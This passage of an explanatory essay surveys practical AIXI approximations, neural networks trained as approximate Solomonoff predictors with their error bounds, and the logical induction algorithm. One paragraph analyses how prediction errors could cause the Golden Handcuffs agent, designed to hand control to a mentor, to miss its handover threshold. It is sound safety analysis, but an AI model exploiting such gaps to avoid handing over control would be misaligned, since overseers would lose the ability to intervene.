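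The comparison algorithms were U-Tree, which grows a single tree using statistical tests, and Active-LZ, which is based on Lempel–Ziv compression. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both on every task where they could run. Active-LZ has to list every possible percept at each step, which took too long in tic-tac-toe. U-Tree had no public reference implementation, so the team wrote and tuned one, and some of its runs stopped early because the statistical tests were slow. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) compares an earlier version of the agent with published Active-LZ results on rock-paper-scissors. The agent reached optimal play within a million steps, while Active-LZ still fell short after a hundred million.

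Pac-Man was the hardest test. The game has a 17 by 17 maze and about 10^60 possible states, but the agent received only 16 bits of observation per step. These covered nearby walls, ghosts and food in its line of sight, the smell of food, and whether a power pill was active. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors. Its score was still rising with more experience and more search, but nobody knows the optimal score, so we can't tell how close it came.

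### What the trees leave out

A tree of depth D can't use anything that happened more than D bits ago. In Pac-Man, each step takes 26 bits, including the action, so a context of 96 bits covers fewer than four steps. Suppose a lamp flashes once to show the robot where the charger will be an hour later. A short program can describe that world, so AIXI gives it a high weight, but no tree of this size can represent it. The trees also generalise poorly, because they treat contexts as similar only when their most recent bits match. Veness and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

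Some of AIXI's guarantees hold for the agent in weaker forms. If trees of the chosen depth can represent the environment exactly, the total squared prediction error after n steps grows no faster than log n, so the average error per step goes to zero. For Hutter's universal mixture, the total stays below a constant, because the mixture contains the true environment, whereas the agent has to estimate the probabilities at the leaves from counts. These results don't bound how far the agent's actions are from AIXI's.

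Veness and colleagues also argue that long-run reward approaches the best possible in environments of this type where no mistake is irreversible, though they admit that the argument "isn't completely rigorous". Requiring mistakes to be reversible rules out the hell environment that stops AIXI from exploring under a dogmatic prior. The argument also assumes that the agent plans to the end of its life, but in the experiments it looked only 2 to 12 steps ahead, and the team made it explore by taking random actions. In Pac-Man, almost every action was random at first, and more than a third still were after 100,000 steps. The team also chose the context depth, horizon and exploration schedule separately for each task, so some of the generality came from human tuning.

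### Better questions about the past

For some years, most work on approximating AIXI enlarged the class of models. Some researchers were also interested in running AIXI's theoretical relatives, such as agents that seek knowledge rather than reward. In 2017, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter surveyed these agents in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* and ran experiments with them in small grid worlds.

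Veness and colleagues had suggested enlarging the class by letting the trees branch on any yes-or-no question about the history instead of on recent bits. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022) built such an agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, with questions written in formal logic. Averaging over all the trees takes no more computation than before, and the main difficulty is choosing the questions.

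Their main test was an epidemic in a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 contacts. Each person has one of four infection states and one of three levels of immunity, so there are more than 10^1,200 possible configurations. The agent sees only test results, and many people go untested. At each step it chooses one of 11 actions, which are to do nothing or to vaccinate or quarantine some fraction of the best-connected people. The researchers generated 1,489 candidate questions, for example about the infection rate in part of the network, and a selection procedure kept those that helped predict rewards.

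The agent learned sensible policies. When vaccines were weak, it quarantined people almost constantly and ended the epidemic quickly. When they were strong, it mostly vaccinated and quarantined at well-chosen moments. U-Tree and PARSS, another tree-based method, failed to improve with the same candidate questions. Yang-Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the agent behaved optimally in at most one experiment. It kept losing reward by vaccinating people who were already at maximum immunity, and it could not have detected this waste with any of the candidate questions. The selection procedure was also essential, since the agent's reward fell during training when the researchers replaced it with a standard one.

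Φ-AIXI-CTW can't add questions once it has started. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) introduces DynamicHedgeAIXI, an agent that removes this restriction by letting a person supply new models while it runs. At every step, the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the reward the agent received. A new model starts with the weight it would have if it had predicted exactly as well as the whole mixture up to then, so a good one can quickly gain most of the weight.

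The agent comes with a bound on the total squared error of its value estimates:

```
total squared error  ≤  4 · k · H³ · r² · log |M|
```

H is the planning horizon, r is the largest possible reward, |M| is the number of models the agent has ever received, and k is the number of times the best available model changes. Adding many models raises the bound only slightly because it depends on |M| only through a logarithm. But the bound assumes that at every step one of the available models correctly describes the environment. Usually all of them are wrong, and then the bound doesn't limit how much the agent loses.

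In the experiments, a program rather than a person replaced the lowest-weighted model every 4,000 steps with a new one that used a larger share of questions known to be informative. DynamicHedgeAIXI far outperformed U-Tree and PARSS on the epidemic task and on a taxi task that the researchers had simplified and shrunk from a 5 × 5 grid to 2 × 5. It adapted faster than a version that let each new model inherit the weight of the one it replaced. In rock-paper-scissors it was less stable than U-Tree but eventually played optimally. Yang-Zhao and colleagues call it the richest direct approximation of AIXI to date but concede that it transfers "a huge burden of learning to the human expert". *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adapts the agent to settings where several agents impose costs on one another.

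### Learning in place of planning

Other researchers changed the planner. MC-AIXI-CTW discards most of its search work after each move and searches again. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposed Self-AIXI, which optimises only its next action and predicts its later ones, using a mixture over policies as well as one over environments. The action it chooses is at least as good as the one it would have predicted, and becomes data for the next prediction, so the predicted policy should improve over time.

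Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's under an extra condition on how the agent values actions it doesn't take. They conjecture that the condition holds outside exotic cases. They also built a runnable version of Self-AIXI from context tree weighting and Monte Carlo tree search, and compared it with an AIXI approximation built from the same two components. In a small sample of five environments, Self-AIXI did better in three and equally well in two. This comparison tests a theoretical idea better than the comparisons with U-Tree do, because the two agents differ mainly in that idea.

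*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) goes further and removes the model of the environment. Its agent, AIQI, directly predicts the total reward that will follow each possible action, as many practical reinforcement learning algorithms do. AIQI learns from past totals, but the total that follows an action is unknown until some time later, so AIQI records totals in its history only at regular intervals. Suppose each total covers ten minutes and the interval is twenty. At minute 41, the history contains the totals that began at minutes 1 and 21, both complete. A separate predictor handles each of the twenty possible starting points, so the agent has a usable prediction every minute.

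AIQI usually takes the action with the highest predicted total, but with a small fixed probability it acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, its value eventually comes within any chosen ε of the best possible. AIXI has no such guarantee, because its policy is deterministic and may stop exploring. The same proof technique removes the extra condition from the Self-AIXI result. However, AIQI's predictors must include the correct predictions for AIQI's own behaviour. Kim and Lee meet this requirement with a reflective oracle, the imaginary device that also lets AIXI-like agents reason about one another. The proof applies to the ideal agent, not to the computable approximation used in their experiments.

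### Evidence for AIXI or for its components

The epidemic has more states than any other environment these agents have handled, but the number of states is a poor guide to difficulty because the agent chose among 11 actions using a short list of questions that people had designed. The size of the raw input is a better measure. The Pac-Man agent received 16 bits of observation per step. DreamerV3, a deep reinforcement learning agent that learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations, had as its main input a 64 by 64 pixel colour image, which contains about 98,000 bits. MuZero, which combines a form of Monte Carlo tree search with a learned neural network model, mastered Go and learned dozens of Atari games from screen images. The search component of MC-AIXI-CTW has therefore scaled better in other designs than its context trees, which have not scaled well.

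Yang-Zhao and colleagues call their result "strong evidence" that AIXI can lead to practically useful agents. That is reasonable as a claim about the design's origin, because they started from AIXI's formula, but the result is much weaker evidence for the theory. Neither context tree weighting nor UCT was derived from AIXI, and both worked well before anyone combined them. In the late 1990s, before Hutter published AIXI, Nobuo Suematsu and Akira Hayashi built an agent that combined prediction trees with planning. Veness and colleagues note that, unlike their own agent, it used only the most probable tree and did not favor simpler trees.

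Those two differences suggest an experiment that could separate the theory from its components. It would keep the search fixed and replace the mixture with its single best tree, and the simplicity weights with equal ones. If performance dropped, that would support averaging over models and preferring simple ones, both of which are central to AIXI. The published comparisons with U-Tree and Active-LZ can't isolate these effects, because those algorithms differ from MC-AIXI-CTW in several ways at once. Even a clear result would support Bayesian mixtures in general rather than AIXI specifically. AIXI differs from other Bayesian mixtures by including every computable environment, and every approximation that runs on context trees gives that up.

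## Neural networks trained to approximate universal prediction

Context trees make Bayesian mixtures practical to compute by shrinking the class of environments. Another approach keeps the class broad and trains a neural network to output the mixture's predictions directly. Developers train language models the same way, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, so some researchers argue that these models already approximate Solomonoff induction.

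### Why log loss leads to the mixture

Log loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to what happened. The loss is one bit if that probability was 1/2 and three bits if it was 1/8. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss over many sequences.

A neural network can match a Bayesian's predictions by learning frequencies, without a list of hypotheses. Suppose the robot's sensor emits a 1 when the charger works and a 0 when it doesn't. Half of the training sequences come from a charger that always works, and the other half come from one that works at random, half of the time. The sequences aren't labelled by charger. Three quarters of them begin with a 1, and five sixths of those continue with another 1, so after a single 1 the network minimises its average loss by predicting another with probability 5/6. A Bayesian who starts with equal belief in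 the two chargers gets the same number, because the first 1 raises the probability of the reliable charger to 2/3, and 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. The probability of another 1 is also the same for both after three 1s (17/18) and after any 0 (1/2).

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) gives the general result. If each training sequence comes from a source ν drawn with probability w_ν, the mixture ξ = Σ w_ν ν has the lowest expected log loss of any predictor. If the sources are all the computable environments, with weights proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), predicting with this mixture is Solomonoff induction.

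Real training stops short of the minimum. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far short:

```
D(ξ‖ρ)  =  Σ ξ(x) · log₂( ξ(x) / ρ(x) ),   over all sequences x

expected log loss of ρ  =  entropy of ξ  +  D(ξ‖ρ)
```

Here ρ is the trained network. Even the exact mixture has a loss equal to the entropy, because the data are partly random. The divergence is the network's extra loss in bits, and the training gap η (eta) is an upper bound on it. Suppose the network predicts 3/4 instead of 5/6 when the first symbol is 1, and otherwise matches the mixture. This mistake adds an average of 0.029 bits in the three quarters of sequences that start with 1, so the divergence is about 0.022 bits. A mistake that occurs in one sequence in a million would add almost nothing to the divergence.

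### Networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks to approximate Solomonoff induction, using data they generated by running random programs. They wrote a small universal language with seven instructions and ran each program for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, keeping at most 256 symbols of output. These limits make the universal mixture computable, and the limited version approaches the original as the limits rise. The team also skewed the sampling so that interesting programs came up 137 times as often, and proved that the mixture can remain universal under such skewing.

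The experiments used five kinds of network, each in three sizes: simple recurrent networks, LSTMs (recurrent networks with a more durable memory), recurrent networks with an added stack, recurrent networks with an added tape, and Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The largest Transformer had only six layers. Each network trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 128 sequences.

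Besides random programs, the team used two easier sources of data. One was random prediction trees, for which context tree weighting computes the exact mixture. The largest Transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM came close. This is the best evidence in the study because the networks' predictions could be compared with the right answer. The other source was a set of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, on which the largest Transformer did best by a clear margin.

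Nobody could compute the exact mixture for the random programs, so the team compared the networks' loss with a loose upper bound on the mixture's loss, based on the length of the program that generated each sequence. All the networks had a lower loss than this bound. Larger networks generally did better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. Transformers trained only on random programs also became slightly more accurate on the algorithmic tasks.

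Grau-Moya and colleagues' Transformers did badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, while LSTMs did better. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) suggests this may have happened because the Transformers used a fixed code for each position in the sequence and weren't trained on the codes for positions beyond 256. A different encoding might help, but as tested, these networks imitated the mixture only up to their training length. Grau-Moya and colleagues don't claim that they are universal predictors.

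A later experiment had worse results for Transformers but is less informative. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, trained a two-layer Transformer on the first 16 bits of a sequence and had it predict the next 64. Over 48 such sequences, it got 54% of the bits right, barely better than chance. The competing methods had a list of 11,250 rules that included the true one. A plain average over the rules that fitted the first 16 bits scored 75%, while an average that favoured short programs scored 65%. The plain average's higher score counts slightly against Solomonoff's prior, which also favours short programs. The Transformer saw only those 16 bits, so its result is weak evidence about networks trained on many sources.

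### How a small gap can hide a large error

Li and Teng ask how much of Solomonoff's guarantee survives when η is above zero. They use the same measure as Hutter, the total expected squared error. In an environment of complexity K, the bound is

```
total squared error  ≤  constant × ( K + η · 2^K )
```

For η = 0.001 bits and K = 20, the first term is 20 and the second is 0.001 × 1,048,576, or about 1,049. At K = 30, the second term is more than a million. With the exact mixture, η is zero and only the first term remains.

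The exponential term comes from openings that are rare under the mixture. Suppose an environment always prints the same sequence, and the mixture gives the opening of that sequence a probability of one in 2^20. Suppose also that a predictor matches the mixture, except that it treats the 1,048 symbols after this opening as coin flips. Each altered prediction adds at most one bit of divergence, but only in the one sequence in 2^20 that starts this way, so the total divergence stays below 0.001 bits. In the environment itself, the opening always occurs, so the predictor makes all 1,048 coin-flip predictions, each with a squared error of 1/2, for a total of 524. Li and Teng prove that errors of this order occur for infinitely many computable environments, so no better analysis could remove the term.

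Such errors barely affect the average across environments. With environments weighted as in training, the average excess error is at most ln 2 × η, or 0.0007. In the example, an error of 524 in an environment with a weight of about one in a million adds only 0.0005 to the average. Random testing would probably miss the error too. Grau-Moya and colleagues evaluated their networks on 6,000 sequences at a time, and a sample of that size has about a 0.6% chance of containing the opening that leads to the error.

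Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models score well on benchmarks yet can fail on rare tasks. The theorem shows that a low average loss is compatible with such failures, but it doesn't show that trained networks fail this way. The predictor in the proof concentrates all its allowed error in one place, and ordinary training may spread the error more evenly.

Their analysis does support giving important but rare tasks a larger share of the training data as a practical remedy. If a family of tasks makes up a thousandth of the data and η is 0.001, the bound on its excess error over an ideal predictor built for that family alone is about 12. If the share rises to a tenth and η stays the same, the bound falls to about 2.6.

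### When the predictor guides an agent

An agent that plans with a learned predictor also determines which predictions matter. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) extends the analysis to this case. The training gap η is now measured on data gathered under an earlier policy. The coverage factor κ (kappa) is the largest ratio of how often the new policy reaches a given history and takes a given action to how often the earlier policy does. If the robot crossed the corridor in one training episode out of 100 and its new policy always crosses, κ is 100.

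The worst-case error becomes K + κ · η · 2^K, up to a constant. With κ = 100, the second term in the earlier example grows from 1,049 to about 105,000. Suwandi proves that infinitely many computable environments reach this order of error. The rarity of the environment and the rarity of the action multiply in full when earlier observations have already revealed which environment the agent is in. If every environment would have looked the same up to the prediction, only κ matters.

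Planning tends to make coverage worse, because a planner picks the course of action with the highest predicted reward. If the model's prediction for one of them is too high, the planner is more likely to pick it. Suppose an agent makes ten yes-or-no choices and then may win a reward of 1. The chance of winning is 1/4 after ten noes and 1/2 after any other sequence. The model predicts all of these chances correctly except the one for ten noes, which it puts at 3/4. Random behaviour produces ten noes once in 1,024 episodes on average, so this error adds less than 0.0008 bits to the divergence. But a planner using the model chooses ten noes every time, and so wins a quarter of the time, when any other sequence would win half the time.

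For returns scaled from 0 to 1, Suwandi bounds the error in a policy's predicted value:

```
value error  ≤  δ(c)  +  √( (ln 2 / 2) · c · η )
```

Here c can be any number of at least 1, and δ(c) is the probability that the policy enters a branch it visits more than c times as often as the training policy did. For c = 100 and η = 0.001, the square root is √(0.3466 × 0.1), or about 0.19. Even if the agent never enters such a branch, its estimate of a plan's value could be off by almost a fifth of the whole range. Reducing that to 0.019 would require a gap η a hundred times smaller. In the example with ten choices, c = 1,024 makes δ(c) zero and the bound about 0.52, while the true error is 0.5.

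Without coverage, a perfect score in training guarantees little about how well the agent will act. Suwandi describes an agent whose training data contain only a safe action that pays off half the time. An untried alternative pays off nine times in ten, but the model predicts that it will pay off only one time in ten. Although η is zero, the planner chooses the safe action and loses an average of 0.4 reward per episode.

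This matters for safety designs that rely on an ideal predictor. Suwandi considers Golden Handcuffs, a proposed agent that hands control to a mentor when its expected value falls too low. An approximate version needs a safety margin because prediction errors can move the expected value across the threshold for handing over control. The margin must be widest in unusual situations. After a history that occurs in one training episode in 1,000, the prediction gap for the rest of the episode can be 1,000 times η. If η is 0.001, the gap can be one bit, which allows a value error of up to 0.59 even if the agent then behaves exactly as in training.

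### The claim about language models

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) makes the strongest version of the claim, concluding that training approximates Solomonoff's prior, M, and that next-token prediction approximates his induction. A language model can compress a text by giving shorter codes to more probable tokens. The model, the compressed text and a little bookkeeping together form a program that prints the text. Wan and Mei add up 2^(−length) over such programs, one for each random seed. The sum never exceeds M, and it rises as the model's loss falls.

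The proof shows that a quantity rises while staying below M, but it doesn't show that the quantity gets close to M. The construction also leaves the model's weights out of the program length by building them into the universal machine, which one could do for any predictor, including a poor one. Wan and Mei report that prompts worked better on text classification when they contained examples on which the model's predictions were uncertain, but one can expect a learner to gain more from unfamiliar examples without assuming a universal prior.

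Others are more cautious. Grau-Moya and colleagues write that "one could argue" that language models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt is a sign that they approximate Solomonoff induction. Genewein and colleagues say that one can view pretraining on internet text as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression that improves with scale, but they say the supporting arguments are neither complete nor conclusive.

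Zenil and colleagues object that minimizing log loss only fits a network to the distribution of its training data. A network trained on internet text with a gap of zero would be the ideal mixture over the sources of that text, but nothing ensures that those sources have weights close to 2^(−K). I think this is the most serious objection to the strong claim. It matters less for usefulness because, as Grau-Moya and colleagues point out, text written by people is better suited than the output of random programs to the tasks people want solved.

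Zenil and colleagues also tested 26 versions of open language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They compared each model with the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, the counting rule that MC-AIXI-CTW uses at the leaves of its trees. A mixture that gives this code a weight of one tenth never needs more than log₂ 10, or 3.32, extra bits to encode a sequence. After 24 digits, the best language model needed 4.5 extra bits on its worst sequence, the median model 36.5 and the worst model 128. When six of the models were tested on up to 256 digits, the excess settled at 7 to 13 bits for three of them and kept growing for the others.

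The 3.32-bit threshold is too strict a test of the claim, because it depends on the weight of one tenth. Solomonoff's mixture is guaranteed only to stay within roughly K bits of the code, where K is the code's complexity. In most programming languages, the code would take far more than four bits to write, so a steady deficit of 7 to 13 bits is compatible with universal prediction. The growing deficits are better evidence against it, though 256 digits is a short run.

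The results also depend on how a model's output is converted into predictions. Zenil and colleagues discarded the probability, up to 83%, that a model gave to anything other than the three digits, and rescaled the rest. The three models whose deficits settled were also the three with the most probability discarded. A separate measure scores preference for simple rules, with the mixture at 0 and the counting code at 1. One model's score fell from 2.47 to −1.74 when the team put spaces between the digits.

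Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, doubt that prediction error is the right standard for agents. If a program can check solutions, as with a proof or code that must pass tests, exhaustive search eventually succeeds without learning. Training speeds up the search, and in their theory each bit of information that the training data share with the solution can halve the search time. Data drawn from Solomonoff's prior would not speed up such a solver, because they contain no particular structure to learn. The theory is limited to tasks with a reliable checker, so it complements the theory of prediction more than it refutes it.

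### Where the gap can be measured

The guarantees of Li and Teng and of Suwandi assume a known bound on η, and Suwandi notes that none of the work linking language models to Solomonoff induction establishes one for a deployed model. A low loss isn't enough, because the loss is the sum of η and the entropy of the source. If a model's loss averages 100 bits per passage of internet text, the entropy might be 99.999 bits or 60. Nobody can compute the entropy, because the sources of internet text and their probabilities are unknown. Comparing models can't show that any model's η is small, only that the worse model's η is at least as large as the difference in their losses.

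Synthetic data remove this difficulty when the list of tasks is finite, their probabilities are known and the length is fixed, because a program can then calculate the exact mixture and compare a network with it. Grau-Moya and colleagues' prediction trees are one such case, and the network's average loss minus that of context tree weighting estimates the divergence. For their random programs, the limits on length and running time make the mixture computable in principle, but there are far too many programs to run.

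No real network could meet the requirement at every length when compared with the full universal mixture. Suwandi proves that any single computable predictor's divergence from the mixture grows without bound as sequences get longer. This is because Putnam's construction yields a computable sequence on which the predictor loses at least one bit at every step, and the mixture gives that sequence positive weight. So for a real network, η is meaningful and the bounds apply only up to a stated length.

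Suwandi proposes using small synthetic worlds to measure how close trained predictors come to the worst cases in the theorems. An experimenter can check every environment in such a world, including those too rare to appear in a random test.

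## Logical induction and the cost of its algorithm

Suppose a known program decides which room will have the charger tomorrow, but the program takes a week to run. The two-room robot has all the information it needs, but it must choose a room before it can finish the calculation. More data, which is what Solomonoff induction learns from, wouldn't help it finish sooner. Mathematicians are often in this position. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which concerns primes that differ by 2, but they couldn't use probability theory to work out by how much.

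Logical induction is a theory of what probabilities a program should give to statements before it finds proofs of them. A program could give every statement a probability of 0, search for proofs, and switch to 1 whenever it finds one. It would be right eventually, but its probabilities would be useless until the proof arrived.

### A market in mathematical statements

In logical induction, a sentence's probability is the price of a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true. A market is a computable sequence of daily price lists, each of which gives every sentence of a formal language a price between 0 and 1 dollar. A theorem-proving program, called a deductive process, adds to a finite set of known theorems every day. On day n, the set might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters.

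A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy each day. The strategy is a formula for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given the prices up to and including that day's. The formula must be continuous, so a tiny change in a price never makes the number of shares traded jump. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes to output its strategy for day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

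Many sentences stay undecided for a long time, so the theory assigns a value to a trader's holdings in every world that is still plausible. A plausible world labels each sentence true or false, obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and labels every theorem proved so far as true.

```
worth(n, W)  =  cash after n days  +  Σ (shares held in φ) · W(φ),   over all sentences φ

A trader exploits the market if the values worth(n, W), taken over all days n
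and all worlds W plausible on day n, have a lower bound but no upper bound.
```

For a sentence φ and a world W, W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in W and 0 otherwise. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, and a market that meets the criterion is called a logical inductor.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process proves the sentence on day 10. On day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, and its shares are still worthless in some plausible world, so its worth could be −$4.50. From day 10 onwards every share is certainly worth a dollar, and the trader's worth on day n is n × 50 cents. The trader exploits the market because it never risks more than $4.50 and its profit grows without limit. A gambler who doubles the stake after every loss doesn't count as exploiting the market, because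 the possible losses have no limit.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If the deductive process then proves "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even if neither φ nor ψ has a proof.

### What the criterion implies

Most of the theory's results come from describing a trader that would get rich if the prices lacked some desirable property. For example, the price of each sentence must converge. If a price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high. It would gain at least 20 cents per cycle and never hold more than one share.

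A similar trader forces the market to price some sentences accurately before the deductive process proves them. Take a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. For each input n, the sentence "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down and can be proved by running the program, but that may take an enormous amount of time. If the price of the nth sentence on day n kept falling below 90 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, make at least 10 cents and repeat. That price therefore has to approach a dollar as n grows, however long the proofs take.

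When a sequence of sentences has no pattern that a trader could use, the prices approach the fraction of those sentences that are true. For example, if nobody can efficiently predict distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for those digits. In the limit, the prices also obey the laws of probability, and the price of a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute is strictly between $0 and $1.

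One criterion yields all of these attractive properties, but each holds only after some unknown day. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a logical inductor learns a pattern "in a timely manner" if the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches the right value as n grows. This definition does not limit how many days of bad prices come first.

### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm that produces such a market has to defeat infinitely many traders, so it introduces them one at a time, with trader k starting on day k. It defines the traders by listing every pair of a program and a polynomial. The polynomial, such as n² + 5, sets the program's time limit on day n. If the program outputs a valid strategy within that limit, the trader uses that strategy for the day, and otherwise the trader trades nothing. Every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere in this list.

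A subroutine called the Budgeter caps each trader's losses. Given a budget of b dollars, it shrinks the day's trade until the trader can't lose more than it has left in any plausible world. For example, if the budget is $2 and the trader has already lost $1.50 in some plausible world, the Budgeter halves a trade that could lose another dollar there. Without a cap, one trader's losses could offset another's profits when the algorithm combines the traders.

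The TradingFirm adds the budgeted traders together. It includes a copy of each trader for each whole-dollar budget, and gives the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). These weights shrink fast enough that the firm can never lose more than $2. If any trader exploits the market, one of its budgeted copies does too. That copy's profits are unlimited even after weighting, so the firm also exploits the market. The algorithm therefore only needs to prevent the firm from exploiting the market.

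That is the task of the MarketMaker, which looks for prices at which the firm's trade can't make money. To see why such prices exist, consider the rule

```
new price of φ  =  old price of φ  +  number of shares of φ the firm buys at the old prices
```

where selling counts as buying a negative number, and any result below 0 or above 1 becomes 0 or 1. Adding dollars to shares is odd, as Garrabrant and colleagues admit, but it works. With k sentences, a list of prices is a point in a k-dimensional cube. The rule moves each point of the cube to a point of the same cube, and it does so continuously because the trading formulas are continuous. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that any such rule leaves at least one point where it is.

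At that fixed point, the firm doesn't trade a given sentence, buys it at exactly $1, or sells it at exactly $0. None of these can make a profit in any world. For example, if a firm buys 0.7 − p shares of each sentence at price p, the rule moves every price to $0.70, where the firm stops trading. If it buys one share regardless of the price, the fixed point is $1.

Continuity also handles self-referential sentences, such as one that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader bought this sentence at any price below 50 cents and sold it at any other price, no price would be stable. A continuous trader has to pass from buying to selling through a price at which it does neither, so the price can settle there.

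The MarketMaker searches through lists of fractions one by one because Brouwer's theorem doesn't give the location of the fixed point, whose exact coordinates may be irrational. It stops when it finds prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. Since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … adds up to 1, the firm's total gain never reaches a dollar, and no trader in the list can exploit the market.

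The same argument shows how weak the protection is against any particular trader. The firm gains less than $1, and its other members can't lose more than $2 in total, so trader k with budget b can gain up to 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For trader 10 with a budget of $5, that is $98,304. At 10 cents a day, this trader could keep gaining for almost a million days before the guarantee required the market to correct itself. Most traders come much later in the list. If the list orders programs by length, a 30-bit program comes after about a billion others, doesn't trade until the billionth day, and then has a weight below 2^(−1,000,000,000).

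### The cost for twenty sentences

Suppose the firm's trade on some day involves 20 sentences. If the MarketMaker tries prices on a grid of hundredths, each sentence has 101 possible prices, so there are 101^20, or about 10^40, price lists. For each list, Garrabrant and colleagues' MarketMaker calculates the trade's value under all 2^20, or about a million, ways of labelling the sentences true or false. A machine that did 10^18 such calculations a second would need about 4 × 10^20 years to check the whole grid, though the search can stop early if it happens to reach an acceptable price list sooner.

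The factor of a million is partly avoidable. The MarketMaker allows all truth assignments, including contradictory ones, so the firm's best case is that everything it bought is true and everything it sold is false. Finding the value of that case takes 20 small calculations. The Budgeter can't use this shortcut because it considers only worlds that fit the theorems proved so far. Even deciding whether any world fits a set of logical statements is the satisfiability problem, and every known method for solving it takes exponential time in the worst case. The Budgeter must do this for every trader and every budget that makes a difference.

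The 10^40 price lists are a more serious obstacle. A cleverer search would usually be far faster than checking a grid, but no known method finds Brouwer fixed points quickly in the worst case. A grid of hundredths may also be too coarse. Suppose a trader buys one share of a sentence at any price below 12.34 cents and sells one at any price above 12.36 cents, shifting smoothly from buying to selling in between. The trader could gain 88 cents at a price of 12 cents and 13 cents at a price of 13 cents, so no price on the grid is acceptable. The permitted gain also halves every day, and by day 40 it is less than a trillionth of a dollar.

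Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time. They call it "underspecified", because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. They do prove a limit on how fast any logical inductor can converge. No program can calculate, for every sentence and every ε, a day after which the sentence's price stays above 1 − ε if the sentence is provable. With such a program, one could decide whether any sentence is provable by running two searches side by side. The first is for a proof, and the second is for a later day on which the price is at or below 1 − ε, for some ε. If the sentence has no proof, its price settles below 1, so the second search succeeds. One of the two searches would therefore always finish, but no program can decide provability in a theory strong enough to describe computations.

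So for any computable deadline, some theorem's price is still too low after the deadline passes. A user can calculate today's prices, given enough time, but can't in general calculate how long to wait for good ones. In the terms used for AIXI, each day's prices are computable, but the limits of those prices are only limit computable. Sterkenburg's worry about stopping Solomonoff's predictor also applies here, because the guarantees concern values that the user never sees.

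Weakening the traders saves only some of the computation, because the search for prices grows exponentially with the number of sentences however simple the traders are. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter presentation of the theory, note that limiting traders to polynomial time is "not crucial to the definition". Weaker traders, such as ones limited to linear time, give a market that needs less computation but detects fewer patterns.

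In the other direction, an inductor that polynomial-time traders cannot exploit contains one that exponential-time traders cannot exploit. The Second inductor consists of the first one's prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, with the nth reading on day 2^(2^n). By that day, a polynomial-time trader has enough time to run an exponential-time strategy for the nth reading. If such a strategy exploited the selected days, a polynomial-time trader could copy it on those days, do nothing on the others, and exploit the original market. This gives the stronger guarantee without a new algorithm, but the fifth reading comes on day 4,294,967,296.

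### A version in Python

*Logical induction in Python*, from the Monastic Academy, a contemplative training centre in Vermont, follows the construction closely. The program accompanies an explanatory article for software engineers, and its author put simplicity ahead of efficiency. Other implementations, if any exist, are hard to find.

Each update takes one trading algorithm and one observation, which is a sentence to treat as true from then on. The program sets a budget for each trading algorithm it has received so far, combines them and searches for prices by brute force. It returns a price for each sentence relevant to the trading algorithms. Sentences consist of basic claims, which are just labels, combined using "and", "or", "not" and "if … then".

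The program leaves out the list of all possible traders because any test that started from it would be far too slow. The user instead supplies a few traders, along with the observations that would otherwise come from the deductive process. The labels differ less from the original algorithm than they seem to, because that algorithm also treats a statement beginning "for every number" as an indivisible unit. It learns arithmetic only from the theorems it receives, which might amount to "number 92,305 or number 19,666 is true".

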